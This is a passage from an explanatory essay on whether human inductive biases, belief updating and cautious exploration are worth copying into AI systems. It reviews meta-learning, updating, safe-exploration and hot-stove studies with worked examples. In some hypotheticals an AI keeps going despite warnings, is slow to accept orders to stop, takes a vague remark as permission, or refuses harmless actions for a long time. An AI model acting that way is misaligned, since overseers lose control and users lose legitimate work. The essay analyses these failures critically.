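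McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used to test a purely Bayesian learner. The network learned from roughly as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The network also took at most five minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner takes between one minute and seven days.

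The same network could also learn from 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, far too much text for the Bayesian learner. Here the benefit of the practice was small. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 19.66 with the practice and 19.75 without it. The difference could be larger when data were scarce. In the 2023 preprint, a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text had a perplexity of 51.2 with the practice and 57.4 without it. The practised network also tended to do better on deeply nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". On one set of grammar tests, its advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the items with nested phrases.

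To check whether the network learned faster because of the intended bias or some other useful one, McCoy and Griffiths removed operations from the prior and repeated the practice. Without the operation for repetition, the network got worse at formal languages that need repetition, as they had expected. In English, the practised network assigned a higher probability to repeats of a sentence it had just processed, which the researchers had attributed to an operation that copies strings, but removing that operation made no difference. They conclude that the method reliably transfers a prior within the kind of task used for practice, but that its effects are less predictable elsewhere. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping that a machine will keep human good sense in unfamiliar situations. They also found the method less effective on Transformers, the type of network behind today's large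 language models, than on the older type they used.

### What the network actually learned

Two groups of critics doubt that the network acquired a prior at all. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, created 5,000 formal languages that ranged evenly from simple to complex. They trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complex ones. If training transfers a prior, the networks trained on complex languages should be biased toward complex rules and do badly on later tests with simple ones. Both sets of networks did about equally well, and much better than networks without this training.

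More surprisingly, practice on a single language could help as much as practice on all 5,000. One language that worked well has strings made of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. Goodale and colleagues think it works because it forces the network to develop a counter, which is useful for many other languages. In support of this, practice gave no benefit to a type of network that can't learn to count in this way. However, they did not look inside the successful networks for a counter, and they acknowledge that their "complex" practice was of medium complexity, because complexity has no upper limit.

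On this account, the network has gained a useful tool rather than a set of expectations. The removal experiment fits this account as well as the original one, since a network never trained on repetition would lack both the expectation of it and the machinery for it. An engineer would need to know which account is right, because a prior indicates something about how a system will generalise when the data leave the question open, while a counter indicates only what it can compute.

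In a comment on the paper, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that training on a new language rewards the network only for predicting the training strings. The prior plays no part in that reward once training has begun. For the small training sets, the original experiments stopped after only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues kept training one of the published networks on the same strings, its predictions improved on those strings but got worse on new ones. This happened to some degree in all 56 languages. A Bayesian learner normally avoids this problem because its prior stays in the calculation however long it runs.

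Stopping early could be seen as a kind of prior, because it favours solutions close to the starting point. Well and colleagues argue that the mathematical result behind this idea assumes a much simpler kind of model, and that the resulting prior isn't guaranteed to match the intended one.

They also criticise the original score because it considers only the 25 most common strings of a language, many of which are usually in the training data already. As a harder test, they used strings of n a's followed by n b's and checked whether the network correctly predicted where each string should end.

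| Training strings | Largest n in training | Score on the 25 most common strings (1 is perfect) | Largest n with the correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

After ten strings with n no greater than 4, the network could end strings correctly up to n = 51, so it had not simply memorised its data. But more data never took it past that point, which shows that it had not learned the rule either. The Bayesian learner found the rule from 1,000 strings and would therefore be right for any n. A further comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes the conclusion about English.

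This network would have received a perfect result under the original scoring. If the prior had been cautious and the test had covered only common situations, engineers would have had no sign that the caution ran out at n = 38. The effect of further training is just as worrying, because developers usually keep training a system after its first few passes through new data. Even if the practice did transfer something like a prior, ordinary training could wear it away.

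### Trusting small samples too much

People also draw confident conclusions from small samples without good reason. Tversky and Kahneman (1971) called this "belief in the law of small numbers." They asked research psychologists to imagine an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result (a test statistic of 2.23), and to estimate the chance that a repeat with 10 people would also be significant on a one-sided test. The median answer was 85%.

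The right answer is a little under half. If the first experiment measured the effect accurately, a sample half as large will on average give a test statistic of 2.23/√2, or about 1.58, which is just below the 1.645 required for significance. The psychologists had training in statistics, but they expected a small sample to resemble the whole population much more closely than small samples do.

The size principle also supports strong conclusions from three examples, but only under a stated assumption about how someone chose them. A person who believes in the law of small numbers is confident regardless of how the sample was obtained, so the size principle is not the same mistake, though it can look like it.

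An AI system with this belief would be dangerous mainly when its first few attempts go well. Suppose a procedure destroys data in 5% of runs. Ten trial runs will all succeed about 60% of the time, and the system will then conclude that the procedure is safe. When an early attempt goes badly, the same belief makes the system too cautious. At least one of the first three runs will fail about 14% of the time, and from a single failure the system would estimate a failure rate of one in three. The two errors hardly cancel out, because too much caution wastes a useful procedure while overconfidence can do unlimited damage.

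### Believing evidence too slowly

People make the opposite mistake in Edwards's task with the two bags of chips. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. Eight red and four blue chips leave a surplus of four reds, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. This is a probability of about 0.97, but people typically estimate it at only 0.7 to 0.8.

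Taking logarithms turns the power w from the slot machine example into a multiplier, c, which gives a convenient formula for conservatism in updating:

log(odds afterwards) = log(odds before) + c × log(likelihood ratio)

As before, c = 1 gives Bayes' rule. An answer of 0.8 corresponds to c = 0.41. A person with c = 0.25, who answers 0.7, can still reach 0.97 but needs a surplus of 16 red chips rather than four.

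Delay matters most when the evidence is a warning. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant in which a dangerous leak has a 1% probability at the start. A sensor gives an alarm 90% of the time if there is a leak and 5% of the time if there isn't, so each alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 18. Under Bayes' rule, one alarm raises the probability to 15%, and a second, independent alarm raises it to 77%. With c = 0.25, the probability after two alarms is only 4%, and it takes seven alarms instead of two to raise it above 50%.

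People have particular trouble with cases like this. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein) describes a failure to recognise that two weak positive signals of a rare event together amount to strong evidence for it. Someone who averages the two alarms will still put the probability of the event at 15%, the same as after the first alarm. An AI that copied this habit could carry on even after receiving enough warnings to justify stopping.

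Slow updating is useful when the evidence is less independent than it appears. If four sensors share a wire and always go off together, their alarms should count as one, and c = 0.25 gives exactly that result. Similarly, ten forged messages from one person giving an AI permission to delete files are one piece of evidence repeated ten times. A system that updated slowly would be harder to fool, but it would be just as slow to believe ten real messages telling it to stop. Modeling where the messages come from would be better than discounting all evidence.

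Slow updating keeps a system close to its initial belief. A system that starts out assuming an unfamiliar action is dangerous will need a lot of evidence before it tries the action, but the same value of c will make it reckless if it starts out assuming the action is safe.

### Weak and strong evidence

A fixed c below 1 can't fully explain how people revise their beliefs, because they sometimes revise them too much. Augenblick and colleagues found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. They propose that people know which way to revise a belief but not exactly how far. People who are unsure how strong a signal is will treat its strength as closer to typical than it is.

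Suppose someone regards evidence of 2 to 1 as typical and perceives every signal as halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between 2 to 1 and its true strength. This person will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Starting from even odds, a signal of 1.1 to 1 should raise a probability from 50% to 52%, but the person will say 60%. A signal of 20 to 1 should raise it to 95%, but the person will say 86%.

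According to *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, the strength of a signal often depends on several features of a situation, and people start from what experience has taught them and adjust only for the features they attend to. People who ignore one feature overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but ignoring several can break this pattern. A designer therefore can't measure how people update their beliefs in one task and assume that an AI fitted to them will make the same errors in another.

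An AI that overreacted to weak warnings would stop too often, and a plant manager who gets a false alarm every morning will probably find a way to turn the alarm off. Overreacting to weak reassurance is worse, because the system might treat a user's vague remark as permission. Underreacting to strong evidence is harmful when the evidence is a clear order to stop, though it could help if an attacker had manufactured a seemingly conclusive case for doing something terrible. On balance, this combination seems bad for a safety-critical system, which should distinguish faint evidence from overwhelming evidence more sharply than people do.

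In a hand-written model, these updating errors are easy to separate from fast learning, unlike the assumption about causes. The size principle is part of the likelihood, and c is a separate number that the programmer can set to 1. A network trained to copy human answers has no such setting and would acquire the errors along with the fast learning.

### Whether machines need human priors

Copying human priors would be more urgent if machines had no other way to learn from few examples. In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues could still cite ARC, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, as a task where people did much better than machines. In each puzzle, the player sees a few examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid.

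People no longer outperform AI systems on the original puzzles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%, for about half a dollar per puzzle.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder one, *ARC-AGI-3*, in which players explore small interactive environments and discover how they work. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the time scored 0.5%. Early scores on a new test can go out of date quickly, though, since people had been well ahead on the original puzzles only two years before.

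A high score on such a test would not show that a model has human-like priors, because the score depends partly on the software that connects the model to the test. Changing that software can raise the score without changing the model's weights or any assumptions they contain.

A correct answer is also weak evidence of how a system reached it. The narrow and broad rules in the computer example agree on the first 4 actions, so both would get full marks on a test of only those 4. Two systems that solve every puzzle on a test can still disagree on a case the test leaves out. A machine may also do well because it has had much more practice than a person. Griffiths points out that a machine's builders can usually get more data, and that this is often easier and more successful than designing good inductive biases. He expects human-like fast learning to remain useful where data are scarce, as in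 cosmology, or where a program has to adapt to a new user before the user gives up on it.

The high-scoring models may have learned some human priors from the enormous amount of human writing they were trained on. Their results on the original puzzles count against the idea that machines will stay far behind people on such tasks unless researchers first extract human biases from psychology experiments. The results don't test whether those biases would make a machine's guesses safer when it has no more examples to go on.

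To find out whether a machine generalises as people do, researchers would need to compare its choices and mistakes with people's on problems that have several defensible answers. The size principle suggests one such experiment, in which researchers could show people and the machine the same three permitted actions, first as a teacher's demonstrations and then as answers to questions the learner happened to ask. A learner that assumes, as people do, that a teacher chooses examples deliberately should become much more reluctant to try a fourth action after the demonstrations than after the answers.

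## Exploring cautiously

A learner can have good reasons to think an unfamiliar action is harmless and still not be sure, so it has to decide whether to try the action. If people make this decision well, their behaviour might be worth copying into a machine. But a cautious learner usually finds out very little about the things it avoids.

### A rule for exploring safely

Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, compared people with an algorithm for situations in which some outcomes are unacceptable. For every option, the algorithm keeps a predicted average payoff, or mean, and a standard deviation that measures how uncertain the prediction is. An option counts as safe if

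mean − m × uncertainty ≥ threshold

Suppose that any payoff below 50 is unacceptable and the multiplier m is 3. An option with a mean of 60 and an uncertainty of 2 passes, because 60 − 3 × 2 = 54. An option with a mean of 80 and an uncertainty of 12 fails, because 80 − 3 × 12 = 44, although it would probably give a higher payoff. Many exploration rules would choose the second option, because they add a multiple of the uncertainty to encourage learning instead of subtracting it. With the same multiplier, the two options would score 66 and 116.

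This strictness is useful because small risks add up over many choices. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the option with a mean of 80 has a 0.6% chance of yielding less than 50. A learner that took 100 independent risks of this size would have a 46% chance of at least one unacceptable outcome. A multiplier of 3 keeps the risk to about 0.1% per choice.

Safe exploration also needs a way to discover which other options are safe. The algorithm assumes that nearby options have similar payoffs, so trying one also reduces the uncertainty about its neighbours. If trying a safe neighbour of the rejected option cuts the uncertainty about that option from 12 to 8, its score rises to 80 − 3 × 8 = 56, and the learner may now choose it. Schulz and colleagues call a safe option an expander if trying it could show that further options are safe, and a maximiser if it could plausibly be the best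 option. The full algorithm picks whichever maximiser or expander has the most uncertain payoff, so it explores quite boldly among the options it classes as safe.

The rule is only as reliable as the learner's predictions. A learner that wrongly put the uncertainty at 8 from the start would take the riskier option straight away. This could easily happen after a distribution shift, because the learner's assumption about how similar neighbouring options are might no longer hold.

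### What people do when one bad choice ends the round

In the first experiment by Schulz and colleagues, 61 people recruited online searched for high payoffs among 21 positions on a line. Each person played nine rounds of at most ten choices. They saw the payoff of one safe position at the start of a round and could then choose any position. If a payoff fell below a red line, they lost that payoff and the round ended. The share of positions with payoffs below the red line varied between groups, from 55% to 80%.

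In the second experiment, 62 people searched a grid of 11 by 11 squares with payoffs from 0 to 100. In five of their ten rounds, a payoff below 50 ended the round. The other five had no threshold, so people could explore freely.

The researchers then calculated how the algorithm's classification of a position affected the chance that people would choose it. A positive number in the table means people chose positions with that classification more often, after allowing for the other two classifications.

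| Classification | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Maximiser | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Expander | −0.44 | 0.13 |

When a position was safe, the odds that people would choose it were about 2.3 times as high in the first experiment and 6.4 times as high in the second. In the first experiment, people avoided expanders, the positions that would have taught them what else was safe. Being an expander multiplied a position's odds of being chosen by about 0.64. In the second experiment, people chose expanders slightly more often than other positions. The avoidance was therefore not consistent, but people didn't show much interest in enlarging the set of safe options in either experiment.

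Of the decision rules that the researchers compared, the one that best predicted choices in the risky rounds scores options by their probability of being above the threshold, regardless of how far above it they are likely to be. If the threshold is 50, an option with a mean of 60 and an uncertainty of 2 and one with a mean of 90 and an uncertainty of 10 are both almost certain to exceed it. Someone who followed this rule would be nearly indifferent between them, although the second yields 30 more points on average. People did not follow the rule exactly, since they also favoured maximisers.

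In the rounds without a threshold, no decision rule clearly did best. But the estimates of how far people generalised from one square to others were similar in both kinds of round. This suggests that people changed how they chose but still learned in the same way, which is encouraging for selective copying. An engineer could in principle copy the cautious choice rule without the human assumptions about payoffs.

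In the first experiment, people who generalised more widely tended to score worse. Caution also depended little on the level of danger. People with 80% of positions below their threshold searched no more locally than people with 55% below it, and Schulz and colleagues suggest that having any threshold at all may make people about equally cautious. If so, a machine that copied them would waste opportunities in mildly risky settings or take too many chances in very risky ones.

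More surprisingly, people scored higher in the risky rounds of the second experiment than in the safe ones. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to people exploring much more of the grid when it was safe. The scores seem to be averages per choice, which may somewhat inflate the results for the risky rounds, because a player who hit a bad square lost the remaining choices and could not lower the average further. Still, the extra exploration seems to have helped little, since people's scores improved significantly over the course of a risky round but not a safe one.

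A round of ten choices also leaves players little time to benefit from what they learn. The researchers simulated players in the risky rounds, using the best-fitting rule and settings estimated from each person. The simulated players explored more than the people did and scored less at first, but were slightly ahead from the ninth choice onwards. Human caution might well have been a disadvantage in a longer game.

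### A separate system for fear

Players in these games could lose at most a few cents. Most learning algorithms add rewards and punishments into one number, which may be a bad idea when a mistake can injure or destroy the learner, because a large expected gain can cancel out the danger. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* that the brain avoids this problem by keeping a separate record of punishments.

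Their model contains an ordinary learner, which estimates the value of each action from rewards and punishments together. It also contains a fear system, which learns how much punishment to expect in each situation and pushes the learner to withdraw. Psychologists call such learned, automatic reactions Pavlovian. The model combines the two with a weight f between 0 and 1:

score of withdrawing = (1 − f) × its ordinary value + f × expected punishment

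score of any other action = (1 − f) × its ordinary value

Suppose picking berries from a thorny bush brings a reward of 1 and pain of 0.6, so its ordinary value is 0.4. Walking away is worth 0. If f is 0.1, picking scores 0.36 and walking away scores 0.06, so the learner will usually pick the berries. If f is 0.5, picking scores 0.2 and walking away scores 0.3, so the learner will walk away more often than it picks.

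In the main version of the model, f rises with uncertainty. The model measures uncertainty by the average size of the learner's recent surprises (the gaps between what it expected and what happened). A new environment usually brings many surprises, so fear influences the learner strongly at first and less once it can predict what its actions will do.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this in simulated grids where the learner had to find a goal worth 1 and lost 0.1 on each painful square. With f fixed at 0.5, the learner accumulated less pain over 1,000 attempts than at 0.1 but took more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9, it lost track of the goal and did badly on both measures. When f varied with uncertainty, the learner accumulated almost as little pain as at 0.5 and needed fewer steps. It also adapted faster with a varying f than with a constant one when the researchers moved the goal halfway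 through.

The simulations give a rather favourable picture, however. The researchers searched for good settings of the varying weight in each environment, and they acknowledge that this shows only that such settings exist. An AI system in an unfamiliar place would have no one to do this for it. The fear estimates and the measure of surprise also started at zero, so the learner had no fear of a painful square until it had experienced some pain. This kind of caution helps only a learner that can survive its first few injuries.

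### The evidence from virtual reality

To look for the same pattern in people, Mahajan and colleagues put 28 volunteers in a virtual sea with jellyfish of four colours. On each of 240 trials, a person could touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back, and the wrong response usually brought a painful electric shock. For two of the colours, the right response avoided the shock 80% of the time throughout. For the other two, shocks initially came half the time whatever the person did. Midway through the experiment, one response became the right one for these colours too.

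People received 89 shocks on average. Someone who responded at random would expect 120, and someone who knew the right responses from the start would expect 66. The researchers had predicted that people would too often withdraw from jellyfish they should have touched, especially while the shocks were uncontrollable.

The direct tests did not establish either prediction. According to the appendix to Mahajan and colleagues, the test for excessive withdrawal in the first half gave p = 0.0504, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the test for a decline in the second half gave p = 0.76. Overall, people touched the jellyfish more often than they withdrew.

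The support for the model comes instead from comparing how well four versions of it fitted people's choices. A lower score means a better fit.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 8,202 |
| With a general tendency to touch or withdraw | 7,960 |
| With a constant fear weight as well | 7,948 |
| With a fear weight that varies with uncertainty | 7,864 |

Letting the fear weight vary improved the fit much more than adding a constant fear. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the direct tests were too noisy because they could not distinguish a withdrawal caused by fear from a random attempt to learn something. Their explanation is reasonable, but uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a fear that simply faded as people got used to the shocks might fit the choices about as well. The researchers say a stricter test would also include jellyfish that became less predictable.

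An *eLife* reviewer of the paper by Mahajan and colleagues doubted that the separate fear system was necessary even in the simulations. An ordinary learner that gave more weight to punishments would probably behave much the same. In the berry example, doubling the weight on pain lowers the value of picking the berries from 0.4 to −0.2, so the learner leaves them alone even without a fear system.

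Mahajan and colleagues accepted this and said they were not arguing that a separate system is necessary. They replied that the brain regions involved in learned fear are well known, whereas brain scans have not reliably located a general sensitivity to punishment. They also pointed out that a separate record of punishments survives when the learner later finds a large reward. The first point matters to neuroscientists, but an engineer who wants a safe machine can ignore it and use whichever version is simpler.

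The same reviewer objected that a large enough reward would still lead the learner to its death. If the berries were worth 10 instead of 1, picking them would have an ordinary value of 9.4. With f at 0.5, picking would score 4.7 and walking away only 0.3. The reviewer suggested a fixed limit that removes dangerous plans from consideration. Mahajan and colleagues replied by pointing to their new discussion of punishment memory. This does not solve the problem, because a learner with a separate memory of danger can still accept the danger if the reward is large enough.

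Large rewards seem to weaken human caution too. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear, but they avoided it less when the rewards were high. So this weakness may be an accurate copy of human caution. Participants also kept avoiding the cue until the end, although the unpleasant event they feared never occurred in 324 trials. A machine that copied both habits could refuse a harmless action for a long time and still accept a harmful one when the reward was big enough.

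The safe-optimisation rule would handle large rewards better if its threshold applied to a separate estimate of harm. In the games that Schulz and colleagues used, the same number measured both danger and reward, so raising an option's predicted reward could also make it count as safe. An engineer who kept the two measures separate could forbid an action regardless of its predicted reward.

### The hot stove effect

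A learner that avoids whatever has hurt it can't discover that avoiding it was a mistake. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001) argue in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that the effect can make people and organisations look averse to risk and novelty even if they have no such aversion.

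Suppose an unfamiliar option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, and the alternative always pays 0. The unfamiliar option is worth +1 per play on average, so a learner with many plays left should take it. But half of the learners who try it will lose on the first play. A learner that quits after this loss values the option at −1 and never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake.

A slightly more patient learner, which keeps playing until its total winnings from the option turn negative, does little better. Half of these learners still quit after the first play, and a few more quit after a run of losses, so about 54% eventually abandon the option. The other 46% continue and learn its true value. The average final estimate across all the learners is about −0.05 per play, compared with a true value of +1.

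The errors go in one direction because a learner keeps testing an option that it overestimates, and would soon discover if it were really worth less than nothing. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that choose an option less often when it seems inferior, without giving it up entirely. These learners collect less evidence about the options they underestimate, so those estimates stay wrong for longer.

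Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias. If the learner in the example had to play three times before judging the option, its total would be negative only if it lost all three times, which happens one time in eight. Slow updating therefore helps here, whereas at the chemical plant it delayed the response to a real warning. The drawback, as Denrell and March acknowledge, is that the same learner will persist for longer with options that really are bad. If an option loses one coin per play on average, three compulsory plays cost an average of three coins. When each loss is as serious as a fire, the learner should probably accept the hot stove effect rather than keep trying the option.

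The effect also makes it hard to tell where a machine's caution came from. A system that learns from its own rewards can come to avoid risky and unfamiliar options without inheriting caution from people. The same system might never become cautious if its first few risks happened to turn out well.

### Learning traps

Generalisation can make the problem worse, because one bad experience can put a learner off many things it has never tried. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief of this kind a learning trap. They studied a trap that arises when people attend to only some of the relevant features.

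Slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) summarise the task. On each trial, a person decides whether to open a package. In one version, opening a blue, square package loses 1 point, opening any other package earns 1 point, and leaving a package closed earns nothing. People who learned the contents of only the packages they opened tended to attend to one feature, either colour or shape, while people who learned the contents of every package attended to both.

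Suppose half the packages are blue and half are square, with every combination equally common. Someone who opens a blue, square package might conclude that blue packages are bad. They will then leave the blue, round ones closed and never discover that those are good. They earn 0.5 points per package on average, while someone who knew the full rule would earn 0.75. Someone who opened everything would also earn 0.5, so the person who avoids blue packages has learned to avoid every loss but earns no more than someone who has learned nothing.

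Rich and Gureckis report that people reliably fell into the trap, even when the researchers made changes that should have helped them avoid it. A machine could fall into it too. Someone watching it would see a careful system that never made a harmful mistake, and would have no reason to suspect that its beliefs were wrong.

### Why children escape the trap

*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) reports that adults are more prone to learning traps than young children. Participants had to work out which wooden blocks were "zaffs", which set off a machine and earned a reward. Any other block brought a penalty. The blocks had spots or stripes, in black or white, and the rule depended on both pattern and colour. For example, every block might be a zaff except the white, striped ones.

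The adults tended to learn a simpler rule that used only one feature, such as "zaffs are spotted". Preschoolers and early school-aged children tried more of the uncertain blocks and learned the real rule better.

Liquin and Gopnik tested whether children did this because they drew different conclusions from the same evidence or because they were more willing to accept losses to get information. After a bad result, children and adults both expected a similar block to turn out badly too, but children were more likely to try it anyway. In a further study, the researchers gave each group the kind of evidence that the other usually collected, and each group then learned the way the other usually did.

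This places the difference mainly in the rule for choosing actions, as in the risky games, where people seemed to change their choice rule. But here the cautious choices led to worse beliefs, so the parts of a cognitive model are harder to separate than they look. If an engineer copied only the beliefs of cautious adults and added a new choice rule, the machine would still start with the mistakes that the adults' caution had produced. If the new rule was also cautious, the machine might never correct them.

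The results also suggest a solution, since adults learned well when someone else's exploration supplied the evidence. An AI system could likewise learn from simulations, records of past accidents or other systems working under supervision, without taking the risks itself. This is harder for dangers that nobody has met before, and records made by cautious people will contain few examples of the actions they avoided.

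Children's exploration has drawbacks. They earned more rewards once they had learned the rule, but they still used their knowledge less efficiently than adults did. Adults also stop children from trying anything too dangerous, and a machine as willing to explore as a child would need similar protection.

### When people become more or less cautious

Human caution also depends on the person and the situation. Liquin and Gopnik cite evidence that adults dislike gambles with unknown odds while children as young as five do not, and that exploration declines further in old age. A model trained on 60-year-olds' choices would probably explore less than one trained on teenagers' choices on the same task.

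*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people tend to avoid uncertain options when overall uncertainty is high. The researchers measured exploration in a setting where it did not compete with earning rewards, so people were not simply staying with a rewarding option. A machine with this tendency would start with what it understood best in a wholly new environment. But the finding concerns choices about what to learn, and a preference for simpler lessons would not necessarily prevent dangerous actions.

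Possible losses can make people explore more. Reitich-Stolero, Aberg and colleagues (2025), in *Rate and noise in human amygdala drive increased exploration in aversive learning*, recorded single neurons while people learned from some trials in which they could gain points and others in which they could lose them. The participants had severe epilepsy, and doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures (Weizmann Institute, *Avoiding Loss*, 2025). On each trial, a sound indicated whether points could be gained or lost, and participants then chose between two shapes, one of which gave better odds.

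In the gain trials, people mostly stayed with the better shape once they identified it. In the loss trials, they tried the other shape more often, even when this meant losing more points in the short term. In both kinds of trial, neurons in the temporal cortex and the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, changed their activity before people explored. The amygdala neurons also fired more irregularly when people faced losses, and Reitich-Stolero and colleagues found that this irregularity contributed to the extra exploration.

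People may explore more when they have no safe option, which could reconcile this result with the risky games, although neither study tested that explanation directly. In the risky games, the threat of a bad outcome made people stay close to what they knew, and they could usually find a position that was almost certainly safe. In the loss trials, even the better shape sometimes lost them points, so they could not avoid losses by sticking with it.

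If this is right, an AI system trained on human choices could become more willing to explore when things are going badly. Suppose a system managing a power grid finds that every familiar setting causes some damage. Trying an untested setting might reveal a better one or turn a small failure into a blackout. A designer who had tested the system only when a safe setting was available would have seen it act only cautiously.

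The threat of loss also affects how widely people generalise. In the companion study, *Aversive generalization in human amygdala neurons* (2025), people heard tones they had learned to associate with gains or losses, and some new ones. They were more likely to mistake a new tone for a familiar one if it resembled a tone that had signalled a loss. This would help a learner avoid new dangers that resemble old ones, but it can also make someone avoid all blue packages after one bad one.

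Anxiety might strengthen these effects, but the evidence is indirect and mixed. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that anxious people may be unable to reduce fear's influence once an environment becomes predictable. In their simulations, a learner with a constant, strong fear explored too little and could remain stuck in a painful place. Reitich-Stolero and colleagues suggest instead that the heightened amygdala activity seen in mood disorders could make people explore too much. The jellyfish experiment used healthy volunteers and the neuron study used epilepsy patients, so neither shows how people with an anxiety disorder would explore.

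## Whether human caution can be copied without human error

Mineault and colleagues answer the worry that people are unsafe models for AI by proposing to copy only people's good traits. Engineers' ability to do this depends partly on whether the bad traits come from false assumptions, a poor way of choosing, or too little time to think.

### Errors that save effort

Resource rationality is a theory of the errors people make to save effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, suggest explaining a mental process by asking which procedure would make the best use of a brain's limited time and computation. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives their formula for the value of a procedure, which in words is

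value = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and resources used

A resource-rational mind uses whichever procedure has the highest value among all those its brain can carry out.

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Before deciding, a person imagines an odd number of possible outcomes and follows the majority. Each imagined outcome has an 80% chance of favouring the right decision.

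| Outcomes imagined | Chance of a right decision | Value if each costs 0.04 | Value if each costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 97% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 98% | 0.62 | 0.89 |

When imagining each outcome takes more effort, the person should stop after three and accept being wrong about 10% of the time. When it takes less effort, they should imagine seven and be wrong about 3% of the time. Their beliefs and goal are the same in both cases.

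Psychologists borrowed part of this idea from AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, AI researchers developed a theory of programs that must act in real time on limited hardware. They called a program bounded-optimal if no other program would perform better on the same machine. By this standard, a procedure that is ideal for a brain could be a poor choice for a data centre.

The theory is easy to misuse, because almost any error looks sensible if thinking takes enough effort. Lieder and Griffiths claim only that cognitive limits seem to play a role in at least some biases. A fair test has to change how much effort thinking takes and check whether the error changes with it.

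Researchers have done this with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to their starting point. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then estimated the number of countries, and their answers were too close to the number on the wheel.

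Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, explain anchoring as a calculation that stops early. The mind starts from an initial guess and improves it in small steps. If each step takes time, the best policy may be to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the initial guess.

In a simplified version, a person starts from an estimate of 10 when the right answer is 50. Each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and the person loses one point for each unit of error. The first step saves 10 points, the second 7.5, the third 5.6 and the fourth 4.2. If the person also loses 5 points for each step, they should stop after three, with an estimate of about 33. If they lose only 2 points per step, they should take six, which brings the estimate to about 43.

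In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this by having people predict when a traveller's bus would leave, using its timetable and a record of earlier departures. In some rounds people lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. The table shows how far the predictions of 24 people moved from their estimated starting point towards the true departure time.

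| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

People adjusted further from their starting point when errors carried a high penalty, and less when taking more time did, as the theory predicts. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the starting point.

Even in the best condition, the predictions covered only 57.8% of the distance. Some of the remaining gap may be due to low stakes, since 100 points were worth one cent. Some may not be anchoring at all, because the researchers drew the departure times at random, and even an ideal forecaster would have guessed too late for the early buses and too early for the late ones. The experiment is good evidence that lowering the penalty for thinking longer reduces the bias, but it doesn't show whether removing the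 penalty would eliminate it.

### Imagining the worst

Anchoring is an easy case for selective copying because nobody would want to keep it. Exaggerated fear of disasters is a harder case. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that this error comes from the same mechanism that makes people think of disasters at all.

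One of their examples is Russian roulette, where the player has a five in six chance of a small thrill, worth 1, and a one in six chance of death, worth −1 billion. Someone who imagined outcomes only as often as they really occur would have to imagine 51 of them to be 99.99% sure of thinking of death. For an equally bad disaster with a one in a million chance, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes just to have an even chance of thinking of it. Almost everyone who imagined outcomes this way would therefore take the risk, although its average payoff is about −1,000.

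The solution is to imagine each outcome with a frequency proportional to

probability × size of the gain or loss

This product is 1,000 for the rare disaster and at most 1 for everything else combined, so the first outcome that comes to mind will almost certainly be the disaster.

This procedure is designed to over-sample extreme outcomes and then correct for this by dividing the weight of each imagined outcome by the size of its gain or loss. But a person who has imagined only the disaster has nothing to weigh it against, so the correction has no effect. They will act as if the disaster were certain and overestimate the expected loss about a millionfold, though they will still make the right decision, which is to refuse.

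To see what happens as the person imagines more outcomes, suppose a less extreme case in which an action has a 1% chance of an accident, with a loss of 100, and otherwise gains 1. In ordinary sampling, the person imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability.

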